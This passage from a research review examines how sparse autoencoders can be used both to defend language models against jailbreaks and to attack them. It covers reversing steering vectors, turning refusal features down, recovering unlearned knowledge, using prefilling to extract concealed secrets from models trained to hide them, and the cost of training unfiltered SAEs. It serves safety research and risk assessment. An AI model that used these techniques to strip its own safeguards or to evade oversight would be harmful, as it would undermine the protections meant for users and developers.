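Gentler steering worked well against one kind of attack, in which software tunes a string of text to append to a harmful request. Slightly amplifying two refusal features cut the attack's success rate from 53.8 to 13.0 percent. The model's MMLU score fell by only three points, and its GSM8K score rose by two. However, O'Brien and colleagues tuned the strings against the unsteered model. An attacker who knew about the steering could tune new strings against the steered one.

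They also tried steering only when a classifier judged the prompt unsafe. The model then refused 85.9 percent of unsafe prompts, compared with 96.0 percent under constant steering, but kept much more of its general ability. The makers of Wild Guard also built the classifier, so it probably misses fewer unsafe prompts on this test than it would elsewhere.

Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025) use two such checks in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*. The first reads the prompt and either refuses immediately, lets the model answer normally, or passes the request to the second check. The second monitors the answer as the model writes it and turns on steering when the risk rises. They trained their SAEs with safety labels and an extra term that gives similar weights to neurons that are active together.

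On Llama 3 8B, replacing a standard SAE with the paper's own raised the gap between refusals of harmful and harmless requests by 20.1 percentage points on JailbreakBench. Both checks use the SAE's features, so some of this gain may come from better detection of harmful text rather than better steering. The defence was also much weaker against attackers with full access to the model.

### A defence built from public suites

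*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) used only public SAEs, including Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Its method, CC-Delta, pairs plain harmful requests with the same requests inside a jailbreak. It compares the feature values on the words that the two prompts in each pair share, which shows how the jailbreak changes the model's processing of the request itself. It then keeps the features that shift consistently across many pairs and steers the model by reversing the average shift.

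Assogba and colleagues chose the features using five kinds of jailbreak and tested the defence on those five and seven others. A thirteenth attack, PAIR, uses a second model to rewrite the prompt up to twenty times based on the target's answers. The safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers, as rated by two automated judges. To check whether the defence made the model worse in other ways, they tracked MMLU, instruction-following and fluency.

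The next table gives safety scores on the first twelve attacks. For each kind of steering, the scores come from the safest setting that lowered none of the three measures by more than 10 points. The ordinary steering vector comes from the same two kinds of prompt, without an SAE.

| Model (Assogba and colleagues) | No defence | SAE steering | Ordinary steering vector | Safety reminder in prompt | Moderation filter on prompts |
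|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

SAE steering clearly beat the ordinary vector on Llama and Qwen, did slightly better on the smaller Gemma model, and about tied on the larger one. A commercial moderation filter beat both methods on all four models, and a written reminder to behave responsibly also beat both on Llama. The comparison somewhat favours the filter because it doesn't penalise the filter for blocking harmless prompts.

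Steering can achieve higher safety scores than the filter if the operator accepts more damage to the model. Under the PAIR attack, with losses of up to 25 points allowed, CC-Delta's safety scores were between 62.9 and 67.5 on three models and 34.1 on Gemma 2 9B, while the filter's best scores were between 36.0 and 43.1. When losses were limited to 10 points, the filter scored higher on every model. Retraining was also sometimes the better choice. One retraining method raised Qwen's safety score to 79.5 on the first twelve attacks and lowered every other measure by less than 4 points, but it used about twice as much training data.

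Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier SAE steering performed poorly because it used only a handful of features and relied too much on their labels. CC-Delta often needed tens or hundreds of features. Labels would have been little help in finding the ones it selected for Llama. The top 25 include features labelled for musicians, health-conscious drinks, Java classes and circular shapes. All 25 were less active inside a jailbreak, and 19 were inactive.

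Once an operator has chosen the features and the strength, the edit becomes a single addition:

x′ = x + α W_dec (m ⊙ Δ)

Here Δ lists the average shift of every feature, m is a list with ones for the selected features and zeros for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The formula doesn't include the encoder because the edit adds the same amounts to the features whatever their current values, and the decoder turns those amounts into one fixed vector.

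An operator can therefore use the SAE to help choose a good vector, compute that vector once, and then steer without the SAE. Running the SAE makes the steering step 13 to 29 times slower. For Llama 3.1 8B, the vector is a list of 4,096 numbers that anyone with the model can add to its activations or subtract from them.

### Inserting an SAE without editing any feature

Inserting an SAE into a model might alone offer some protection against attacks, too. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, without changing any features. They tested six Gemma, Llama and Mistral models with two attacks that add a tuned string to a harmful request. The median success rate fell from 55.0 to 19.1 percent for one attack and from 19.4 to 9.7 percent for the other.

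According to the main text, the attacker tuned each string against the model under test, including its SAE. A figure caption instead describes the same numbers as results for strings carried over from the unprotected models, which would be an easier test to pass. The attacks also ran for a fixed number of steps, so a longer attack might do better.

Some of the protection may come from lost information. On Gemma 2 9B, attack strings tuned against the unprotected model succeeded 0.9 percent of the time when the SAE used about 11 features per token, and 21.2 percent when it used about 310. An SAE that uses fewer features generally gives a rougher copy of the activation, which can disrupt ordinary answers as well as attacks. Saiyed and colleagues report a trade-off between protection and normal performance that depends on the layer.

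Their results are weak evidence that SAEs help anyone build better attack strings. For the first attack, strings tuned on models with an SAE had a median success rate of 12.7 percent on unprotected models, compared with 8.8 percent for strings tuned on other unprotected models. But the 12.7 percent figure includes strings tuned on the SAE version of the model being attacked, while the 8.8 percent figure excludes strings tuned on the same model. For the other attack, strings tuned on models with an SAE did worse, at 11.9 percent compared with 15.3 percent.

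### Suppressing hazardous knowledge

Unlearning means making a model unable to use some of its knowledge while leaving the rest intact. Researchers often measure it with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tests unlearning with SAEs on the WMDP biology questions, using two 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat models, one from each of the first two generations.

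Suppressing single biology features made the models fail some of the questions, with minimal side effects outside biology. Setting the features to zero didn't work, so Farrell and colleagues had to use negative values. One likely reason is that a feature carries only part of what the model knows about a subject. When it is set to zero, other features and the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't explain can still supply the answer. A negative value removes the feature's contribution and also pushes the activation away from the subject.

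Suppressing several features at once removed more topics but did more damage elsewhere. The damage was at least as large as that from Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, an existing method that retrains the model. Farrell and colleagues conclude that either SAEs or the methods for editing with them must improve before editing with SAEs can compete with retraining.

A low score on a multiple-choice test doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because steering can lower the score by disturbing how the model chooses an answer, as Phi-3 Mini's preference for option C shows. Good results in other subjects make such a disturbance less likely, but they don't show whether the model can still answer harmless biology questions.

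*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) is more optimistic about conditional edits. Conditions are especially useful here because a negative clamp applied everywhere would push all text away from biology, including unrelated text. But even a perfect conditional edit would leave the knowledge in the weights. The operator of a hosted model could use the edit to keep users from reaching that knowledge, but anyone with their own copy of the model could switch the edit off.

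### How good SAEs are as editing tools

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for steering, in which a model must follow an instruction while working a given concept into its answer. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, which was a serious setback because their labelled catalogue of concepts should suit the task well.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad and colleagues replied that SAEs steer well if the user selects the right features. A feature's label doesn't show what steering with that feature will do, so they tested the effect directly by changing a single feature and examining how the model's next-word predictions changed.

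Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, agree that AxBench underestimated SAEs. When they selected and labelled features with a supervised method, which learns from labelled examples, SAEs came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a low-compute form of retraining that adds a few small matrices to the model. This weakens the case for SAEs as a shortcut, because someone with labelled examples and the weights could also train a LoRA or compute an ordinary steering vector.

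In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) used SAEs to steer a model towards asking one of seven types of question, such as a question about causes or about alternatives. On Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope, steering scored higher than a written instruction for five of the seven types. The scores are somewhat inflated because Morise reports the best result over many settings for each type. Unlike prompting, the method also required thousands of example questions for each type.

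Choosing which features to steer with remains difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared SAE methods on three tasks and found that none improved consistently as it used more features. Beyond some point, the added features did little or worked against the goal. Assogba and colleagues tested 13 Gemma Scope SAEs that differed in sparsity and found that neither sparsity nor reconstruction error, the usual quality measures, reliably predicted how well an SAE would steer.

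In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including several people who built Gemma Scope, found that SAEs also did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The team then gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, although DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

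Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that simple methods matched SAEs at tasks such as spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data. They don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. Neither study tested steering, so neither settles the dispute over AxBench.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* offers a possible reason for all these results. It tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, even though they explained about 71 percent of the variance. If real dictionaries are similar, many concepts that a user wants to edit will have no clean feature. However, artificial data may not closely resemble a language model's activations.

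### What this means for misuse

Most of the evidence supports the view that if SAEs are poor editing tools, they should also be poor attack tools. But a defence must stop many different attacks while leaving ordinary answers intact, whereas an attacker may need only one harmful answer. A feature that is useless as a safeguard could therefore still help an attacker.

Damage to the model's general ability matters more to the attacker than to the defender, though. Phi-3 Mini could still refuse when its exam scores had nearly halved, because refusing takes little skill. An equally damaged model that complied would give poor technical help.

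If Arad and colleagues are right about feature selection, attack studies that sample features at random, as *The Rogue Scalpel* did, underestimate what a skilled user could do with a suite.

A more direct concern is that an attacker could reverse the sign of a defensive edit. This is trivial for a fixed vector like CC-Delta's, and Assogba and colleagues acknowledge that others could repurpose their method to produce undesirable behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues, who turned refusal features up in Phi-3 Mini, cite a 2024 post by Shabalin and others that turned refusal features down in the same model as a jailbreak. Yeon and colleagues had to test both signs of every direction to see which one made the model safer, and the same test can show which one makes it less safe.

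Reversing an edit won't always reverse its effect, because the later layers of a model don't respond in proportion to a change. Reversing an edit also requires editing activations, which people with an open model can already do. O'Brien and colleagues argue on these grounds that feature steering adds nothing to the threat from existing techniques, such as retraining a model to remove its safeguards.

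CC-Delta is the best reason to doubt that argument. It gave defenders a more selective vector than they could get by averaging activations, so a reversed version might do the same for attackers. Assogba and colleagues didn't test this. But an attacker with the weights can already remove the refusal direction, which makes the model comply with most harmful requests and does little damage to its general ability. A reversed CC-Delta vector would increase the risk from an open model only if it beat that method, which leaves little room for improvement.

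Reversing an unlearning edit by amplifying a feature for hazardous biology is less promising still. It might make the model bring up the subject more often, but it couldn't supply facts the model never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified the philosophy feature, Phi-3 Mini brought philosophy into unrelated answers and made more mistakes, including a claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

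## Recovering hidden knowledge and training other models

"Extraction" can mean getting a model to reveal something its developer trained it to conceal, recovering knowledge that unlearning should have removed, or copying a model's abilities into another model, which researchers call distillation. A suite might help with each. Someone could read a concealed fact from the active features, steer a model back towards a subject it has unlearned, or use features to choose training data for a new model.

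### Concealed knowledge

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used a word game to study concealment. They retrained Gemma 2 9B into 20 versions, each with its own secret word. Each version gives hints about its word but never says it or confirms a correct guess. The word did not appear in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to give.

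They then tried several ways of finding the words. One used an SAE from Gemma Scope to pick out the features that were most active while the model wrote its hints, and matched each feature to a word. The closest alternative was the logit lens, which takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's final step, which turns vectors into word probabilities. This shows which words the model ranks as most probable partway through its computation, and it requires the weights but no SAE. Prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue from there, so it needs neither the weights nor an SAE.

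The table shows how often each method found the word, using ten prompts per model for most methods.

| Method (Cywiński and colleagues) | Access needed | Word found at least once | Average accuracy per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompt | Prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Prefilled reply, before the game | Control of the reply's opening | 15% | 2% |
| Prefilled reply, after three turns | Control of the reply's opening | 70% | 57.5% |
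| Second model guesses from the hints | Prompts | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | Weights | 35% | 16.5% |
| SAE, one guess | Weights and suite | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | Weights | 75% | 35% |
| SAE, five guesses | Weights and suite | 55% | 35% |

The SAE never did better than the logit lens. With five guesses per prompt, the SAE found the secret words of 11 models and the logit lens found those of 15, a difference that could be due to chance. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the logit lens is well suited to single-word secrets, and that SAEs might do better on more abstract ones. They also doubt that guessing from hints, the most successful method, would work on a model that was hiding an objective.

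The same group tested more complicated secrets later that year in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They kept the word game and added two kinds of model. One, also based on Gemma 2 9B, answers as though it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. The other, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follows a coded instruction in the prompt but refuses to decode it. A smaller model, the auditor, read one exchange and what a given method had found, then guessed the secret. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and Goodfire's release.

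When the prompts asked for the secret directly, the auditor identified the gender and the coded instruction more than 90 percent of the time with either prefilling or a related method that has the model write the user's side of the conversation. Random guessing would get the gender right 50 percent of the time. For the coded instruction, the auditor had five guesses and a judge scored the best one. The SAE and the logit lens also helped the auditor with both secrets, but less. No method worked well on these prompts in the word game. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, in which case its activations may not contain it.

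Prefilling has its own weakness, since its success depends on the opening used. In preliminary tests on gender, ten different openings had success rates between 44.6 and 88.0 percent, so the worst were no better than chance. The researchers could choose the best opening because they knew the answers, but somebody looking for an unknown secret could not choose it that way.

The comparison may also underrate SAEs. The auditors were small models that struggled with long lists of features, and a person might have read the same lists more accurately. For the Llama model, the researchers had to use layer 50 because it was the only layer for which Goodfire had released an SAE. Feature descriptions also helped the auditors less than lists of related words.

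By contrast, the earlier experiment's results for both the SAE and the logit lens are probably too high, because the 20 models in the table trained only on the word game. In a first draft of the later paper, the models had trained almost entirely on the game, which left traces of the secret in their activations and made the internal methods look unrealistically good. The group fixed this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat.

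These experiments show that a suite remains useful after someone retrains the model. SAEs trained on the original Gemma and Llama models could still be used to recover secrets from the retrained versions. A single suite could therefore help people inspect many private variants of Gemma, if they have each variant's weights. But with those weights they could also prefill replies or use the logit lens, and neither paper found a case where the SAE clearly beat both.

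### Knowledge removed by unlearning

A model that has unlearned a subject gives wrong or evasive answers instead of refusing. An attacker who samples many answers may see the right one among them without knowing which it is. In *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (2024), Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues tried to make the right answer common enough to stand out. Without using an SAE, they steered a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had retrained to forget Harry Potter. Their steering vectors contrasted questions about the books with similar questions that don't mention them.

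They sampled 2,000 answers to each of 62 questions and scored each answer by how common its words were across the sample. They measured how well this score separated right answers from wrong ones using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

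| Model (Seyitoğlu and colleagues) | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 0.98 |
| After unlearning | 0.75 |
| After unlearning, with steering | 0.92 |

Steering reversed about three-quarters of the effect of unlearning. However, the unlearned model already scored well above 0.5 without steering, so it was still revealing much of the knowledge. For a few questions, the steered model gave correct answers slightly less often.

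The method failed in two other tests. The first used 40 questions about two fictitious authors. A small model had been trained on information about them and then made to unlearn it. For almost all the questions, steering either did not change how often the model gave the right answer or made it less frequent. The second test used GPT-2 XL after an editing method had replaced individual facts with false ones. Steering weakened the false answer but did not restore the true one.

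Seyitoğlu and colleagues think that the breadth of the subject explains the difference. A model has many connections between Harry Potter and his best friend, through their school, their adventures and articles about them, and steering towards the subject can restore some of these connections. But it may have learned a fictitious author's birthplace from one sentence. If they are right, unlearning a broad field such as hazardous biology might be easier to reverse than unlearning one person's address, but they did not test any hazardous subject. The three tests also used different models and different unlearning methods, either of which could explain the results.

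They didn't test whether a suite would make recovery easier. Farrell and colleagues did use SAEs, but they measured how well suppressing features removed knowledge, not how well amplifying them restored it. On the Harry Potter questions, a direction chosen from a suite would have little room to improve on 0.92, since the original model scored only 0.98. There is more room for improvement on narrow facts, but amplifying a feature can't restore a fact that the model no longer contains.

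Recovering unlearned knowledge also matters only if the original model is unavailable. Anyone who wants Llama 2's knowledge of Harry Potter can download Llama 2. The risk is harder to dismiss when a developer publishes only the unlearned version, but even then an attacker has the weights and can steer the model without an SAE.

### What a student model learns from

In distillation, a new model, the student, learns to imitate an existing one, the teacher. The simplest way is to train the student on text that the teacher has written. If the teacher's probabilities are available, the student can learn from those instead, by minimising this loss for each token:

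L = −Σ p_T(y) log p_S(y)

The sum runs over every possible next token y, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to y. Suppose the teacher is completing a sentence about Australia's capital and gives Canberra 90 percent and Sydney 8 percent. The teacher's text will usually contain "Canberra", but a student trained on the probabilities also learns that Sydney is the most plausible mistake. The probabilities carry more information per example, but hosted services often return only text or the probabilities of a few top tokens.

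A suite could help with this in two ways. It could show which features the existing training examples fail to activate, which would help the trainer choose or write new ones. It could also supply extra targets, so that the student learns to reproduce the teacher's feature values as well as its words. To compute those values, the trainer has to run the teacher and record its activations. A trainer who can do that could train the student to match the activations directly, and could also start the student from a copy of the teacher's weights.

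### Training with features in *Qwen-Scope*

In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen team tested the use of SAE features to choose training data. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. They ran a sample of existing safety data through an SAE and used the labels to list the safety-related features. They then had other language models, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, write new requests and suitable answers for features that the data rarely or never activated, and kept only the examples that activated the intended feature.

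The resulting data covered 99.74 percent of the target features, but the team had filtered it for those features, so the effect on the trained model is better evidence. The table compares several training mixtures, all built on the same 50,000 general examples.

| Safety data added (*Qwen-Scope*) | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
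| 8,000 existing examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic without features | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic chosen by feature | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Choosing by feature improved accuracy by 5.75 points over ordinary synthetic data and by 6 points over existing data of the same size. All of that gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests, as the model answered slightly more of the harmful ones. Every percentage in the two middle columns is a multiple of 0.5, which would fit a test of 200 requests of each kind. If so, the 4-point rise in answers to harmful requests is eight requests and could easily be chance. The 15.5-point fall in unnecessary refusals is 31 requests and probably isn't due to chance.

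The result also nearly matches training on 120,000 safety examples, 15 times as many. That comparison is less reliable because accuracy doesn't rise steadily with the amount of data. With 40,000 existing examples it was 70.25 percent, lower than with 8,000. Counting examples also leaves out the work of training an SAE, labelling its features and filtering the data. People who use a public suite don't have to train the SAE, and sometimes don't have to label its features either.

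This is close to distillation, since Qwen3-8B was learning from text written by OpenAI's models. But the SAE was for Qwen3-8B, so it showed what that model's existing training data was missing and revealed nothing about the models that wrote the answers. The experiment is therefore evidence that a suite can help people train the model it describes, but not that it can help them copy that model into another. The same selection method might also make harmful training data more effective, though removing the refusal direction already weakens a model's safeguards without training.

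The team also put features directly into the training loss, to stop models from slipping into another language:

L = L_text + λ L_reduce

L_text is the usual next-token prediction loss. L_reduce penalises the features of an unwanted language when they rise above their usual level in text written in other languages. After ordinary training on the larger of two datasets, Qwen3-1.7B slipped into Chinese in 0.81 percent of its responses. The feature loss cut this to 0.22 percent, and a baseline penalty cut it to 0.53 percent. On Qwen3-8B the baseline did nearly as well, reducing the rate from 0.96 to 0.70 percent, compared with 0.66 percent for the feature loss. Most scores on general benchmarks changed little, but some fell by two or three points.

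This shows that features can serve as training targets within one model. A student with a different architecture has different activations, so its trainer would first have to learn a mapping between the two models' activations.

An unsuccessful experiment may matter more for distillation. The team tried to steer a model into producing better answers, which it could then learn from by reinforcement learning. Steering couldn't produce correct answers to problems that need several precise steps, and it risked making the text less fluent. So the team used it to produce bad examples. They amplified features linked to endless repetition, added one such answer to each group of normal ones, and trained the model to avoid it. In all three models they tested, repetition fell faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Steering a teacher model may therefore work well for producing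 mistakes to avoid but poorly for teaching skills, which would also limit someone trying to misuse it to train a student model on difficult technical work.

The suite's other uses involve sorting data. The team flagged English text as toxic whenever any of a few chosen features was active. This reached an F1 score above 0.90, where F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that get flagged. The team used 4,000 labelled examples to choose the features, but 400 gave about 99 percent of the performance. Features found in English worked well on Russian and French, less well on Arabic and Chinese, and worst on Amharic. The paper doesn't compare this method with a trained classifier, which is a significant omission because Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods matched SAEs on similar tasks.

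They also used features to estimate how repetitive a benchmark is. If a few questions activate most of the features that the whole benchmark does, the rest probably add little. Across 17 benchmarks, this estimate had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with a direct measure, which was how quickly a random subset of questions reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of 26 model checkpoints. Both measures tend to rise with the number of questions, so size could explain part of the agreement, although one very large benchmark scored low on repetition. In a comparison of two mathematics benchmarks, a set of competition problems activated 63 percent of the features that a set of school problems did, while the school problems activated only 10 percent of the competition set's features.

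None of these experiments trains a separate student model from a teacher's suite, and McDougall and colleagues don't list distillation among the open problems for Gemma Scope 2. The two papers, both from suite publishers, offer no evidence that a student learns better or more efficiently this way, but they can't rule out that others have tried it.

### Replacing a model's MLPs with transcoders

Someone who wanted a working model without training a student couldn't build one from a suite's transcoders alone, because transcoders replace only the MLPs. Attention SAEs can't replace the attention blocks, since they only reconstruct what the host's attention has already computed. The builder would still need the attention blocks, token embeddings and output layer from the host's weights, which also include the original MLPs.

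The transcoders aren't smaller than the MLPs they replace, either. Each MLP in Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons with three weight vectors each, two for input and one for output, for a total of 30,720 vectors. The suite's smallest transcoder for a layer has about 16,400 features with two vectors each, or roughly 32,800 vectors, and the largest has about 17 times as many vectors as the MLP.

Replacing MLPs with transcoders also makes the model's predictions worse, but how much worse is unclear. McDougall and colleagues judge their transcoders mainly by the variance they leave unexplained, and give no accuracy figure for a Gemma model with all its MLPs replaced. Unexplained variance is a poor guide to accuracy. When He, Wang and colleagues let their Qwen3 SAEs use more features per token, the explained variance hardly changed, but the model's predictions generally improved.

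Small errors could add up quickly. Suppose that replacing any one of the 26 MLPs in Gemma 3 1B raised the loss by 0.05, and that these increases summed. Replacing all of them would raise the loss by 1.3, and the model would on average give the correct next token about 27 percent of the probability it gave before. The actual increase could be larger or smaller, since later layers may amplify an earlier error or partly correct it.

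McDougall and colleagues reduced this problem in a few of their networks with a short extra round of training. It used the following loss:

L = (MSE + αβ KL(p, p̂)) / (1 + β)

MSE is the usual reconstruction error. KL measures how much the host's next-token probabilities with the network inserted, p̂, differ from the original ones, p. The factor α rescales this term to the size of the reconstruction error, and β sets its weight. This is a form of distillation in which the original model is the teacher and the student is the same model with one part replaced. It also requires the host's weights, because the training signal must pass back through the host's later layers.

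## Filtering, hosted access and tampered copies

Of the main suites' publishers, only Goodfire reports removing features before release. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company removed about 30 percent of the features in its Llama 3.1 8B SAE and about 3.5 percent of those in its 70B SAE. These figures include dead features, which never become active, so they don't show how many features Goodfire judged harmful. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes. McGrath and colleagues trace them to LMSYS-Chat-1M, the public collection of a million chatbot conversations used to train the SAEs.

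### What the publishers said about misuse

McGrath and colleagues thought it was safe to release SAEs for the leading open models of the time. They didn't expect such SAEs to meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the underlying model "does not seem sufficiently capable for that".

This argument is about the model rather than the SAE. If a model can't give useful help with a biological weapon, an attacker gains nothing by getting past its refusals, whatever the method. But the argument gets weaker as open models improve, and Goodfire's post cites no evaluation of either risk. McGrath and colleagues promise to develop safety evaluations as the basis for a Responsible Scaling Plan, a policy that ties a developer's precautions to what its systems can do. O'Brien and colleagues argue that people with the weights can already remove a model's safeguards. That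 argument would still apply to a more capable open model, but McGrath and colleagues don't make it.

The features Goodfire filtered out were mostly for graphic text, which even a weak model can write, but its argument is about harms that require more skill.

Google DeepMind published both Gemma suites under a permissive licence to speed up research. McDougall and colleagues repeat the suggestion, made with the first suite, that researchers might use the SAEs to find new jailbreaks. They pair this with red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses before others do, in a list of uses meant to help make models safer. In its September 2024 post *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, Goodfire describes work with the testing company Haize Labs and also looks forward to using steering to elicit jailbreaks and additional capabilities.

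Both publishers therefore considered finding jailbreaks a legitimate use, but only Goodfire reports filtering. McDougall and colleagues trained their chat SAEs partly on responses to prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the same collection Goodfire's harmful features came from, so their suite probably contains similar features.

He, Shu and colleagues present Llama Scope as a way to save other researchers from training their own SAEs, and mention that the features might improve safety. The Qwen team's ban on misuse is the closest any of the other publishers comes to a risk statement. A model card for *Qwen-Scope* lists a custom licence instead of a standard open-source one. The ban doesn't show how much the tools would help someone who ignores it. In their papers and posts, the publishers report no test of whether a suite makes an attack easier than it already is with the weights alone.

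### Whether removing features works

Deleting a feature from an SAE removes its detector, its direction and its label, but doesn't change the model. In the toy example from the first section, the third feature was the only active one. Without it, the SAE would reconstruct nothing, but the model would still run on the activation (3.4, 3.7). Someone with the model's weights could still compute a direction for the missing concept from contrasting prompts, so filtering mainly inconveniences people who search for concepts by label.

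Filtering also depends on recognising the harmful features. Goodfire doesn't explain how it did this, but with thousands of features to check, it presumably relied on labels or sample passages. Goodfire had Anthropic's model Claude write the labels after reading passages where each feature was active, and says this can fail for many of the most influential features. These are often active on punctuation or on the special tokens that mark the parts of a chat. Claude tends to describe the token and miss what the model being studied stores there about the surrounding text. A filter based on such labels would therefore be least reliable for some of the features that affect behaviour most.

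The results in the section on refusals suggest that filtering features by topic does little to protect refusals, because random directions can break them too. Korznikov and colleagues sampled their features from Goodfire's public 8B SAE, which had presumably been filtered, and those features still broke refusals about as often as random directions did.

Goodfire says on its model card that it removed toxic features from the 70B SAE before release, yet the SAE still contained the refusal features whose ablation made Llama 3.3 70B refuse far less often. A filter for toxic content would not target refusal features. A publisher that removed them as well would also take away the features that defenders amplify.

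Removing toxic features has a similar drawback. The Qwen team's classifier for toxic text depends on such features, and a filtered suite might lack them. Goodfire accepts that safety researchers have good uses for the unfiltered SAEs and offers them on request.

### The cost of training a new SAE

A determined attacker could also train an unfiltered SAE. A whole suite takes a lot of compute to train because it covers every layer, often with several SAEs per layer, but steering needs an SAE for only one layer.

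Lieberum and colleagues give enough detail for a rough estimate. For an SAE with 131,000 features, they could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors. They trained SAEs of this size on 8 billion tokens, which at that speed takes about a day:

(8,000,000,000 ÷ 4,096) × 0.045 seconds ≈ 88,000 seconds ≈ 24 hours

This leaves out the compute needed to run the host model and produce the activations. By the usual rules of thumb, training a network takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running one takes about two. An SAE of this width for Gemma 2 9B has just under a billion parameters, so training it takes about 6 billion operations per token. Running all of Gemma takes about 18 billion, or about half that if the SAE is trained on a middle layer, because the run can stop at that layer.

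At the same speed, the whole job would take roughly three or four days on the eight chips, or 500 to 800 chip-hours. At two dollars per chip-hour, that would cost $1,000 to $1,600, not counting failed attempts or labelling the features. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes to store the activations for one such SAE, but somebody training a single SAE could discard each batch of activations after using it.

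Others have trained SAEs on far less data. *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80*, a July 2026 SAE for one layer of Qwen3-8B, was trained on about 100 million tokens, an eightieth of the number in the estimate. Its publisher reports that it explains about 80 percent of the variance. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) took about four hours to produce, including collecting activations.

*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model, with 110 million tokens of programming text for each SAE. Its publisher built it to help train a second model, a small draft model that speeds up the original by predicting its next tokens. The draft model works alongside the original and doesn't replace it.

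Whoever trains an SAE also chooses its training text. HuggingAnalist's *sae qwen2.5 0.5B res* lists jailbreak prompts and examples of safe and unsafe behaviour among the training data for SAEs on a small Qwen model. Such text is a sensible choice for studying safety, but it also produces the kind of features that Goodfire removed. Anyone who wanted those features for Llama could train an SAE on the same public conversations that Goodfire used.

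It is less clear how well a cheap SAE would steer. Goodfire found that features from SAEs trained on a more varied mix of text were often interpretable but worse for steering, and suggests that features become interpretable before they become useful for steering. If so, an SAE trained on 100 million tokens might have features that are easy to label but steer poorly. However, McGrath and colleagues found that SAEs with fewer features than usual steer better, and those are cheaper to train. Even at the higher estimate, the cost would not deter a well-funded attacker, and a casual one could use the refusal direction without training anything.

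### Goodfire's hosted service

A company that hosts a model can control how people use it in ways that the publisher of a file cannot. Goodfire started with a chat interface for steering Llama 3 8B in September 2024 and added Llama 3.3 70B to a paid API that December. Users could raise or lower individual features, or describe a behaviour and have a tool called AutoSteer choose the features and their strengths.

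McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* lists the safeguards on the service that became Ember. Besides removing features, Goodfire filtered user inputs and model outputs. Safety researchers could ask for access to the removed features, and Goodfire decided each request individually.

The output filter is potentially the most useful of these safeguards because it checks the text itself, so nobody has to predict what a feature will do. It is also the one that a downloadable SAE can't have, since people running their own copy would leave it out. But Korznikov and colleagues obtained harmful text through the service with an innocuous-looking feature, so the filter missed at least those examples.

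Steering also made the model less accurate. McGrath and colleagues asked the 70B model about the Andromeda galaxy while steering it to talk like a pirate. As they increased the steering strength, the answers gradually got worse until every factual claim was false. The pirate talk remained coherent, and the language model grading the answers still gave them high scores because it wasn't checking facts.

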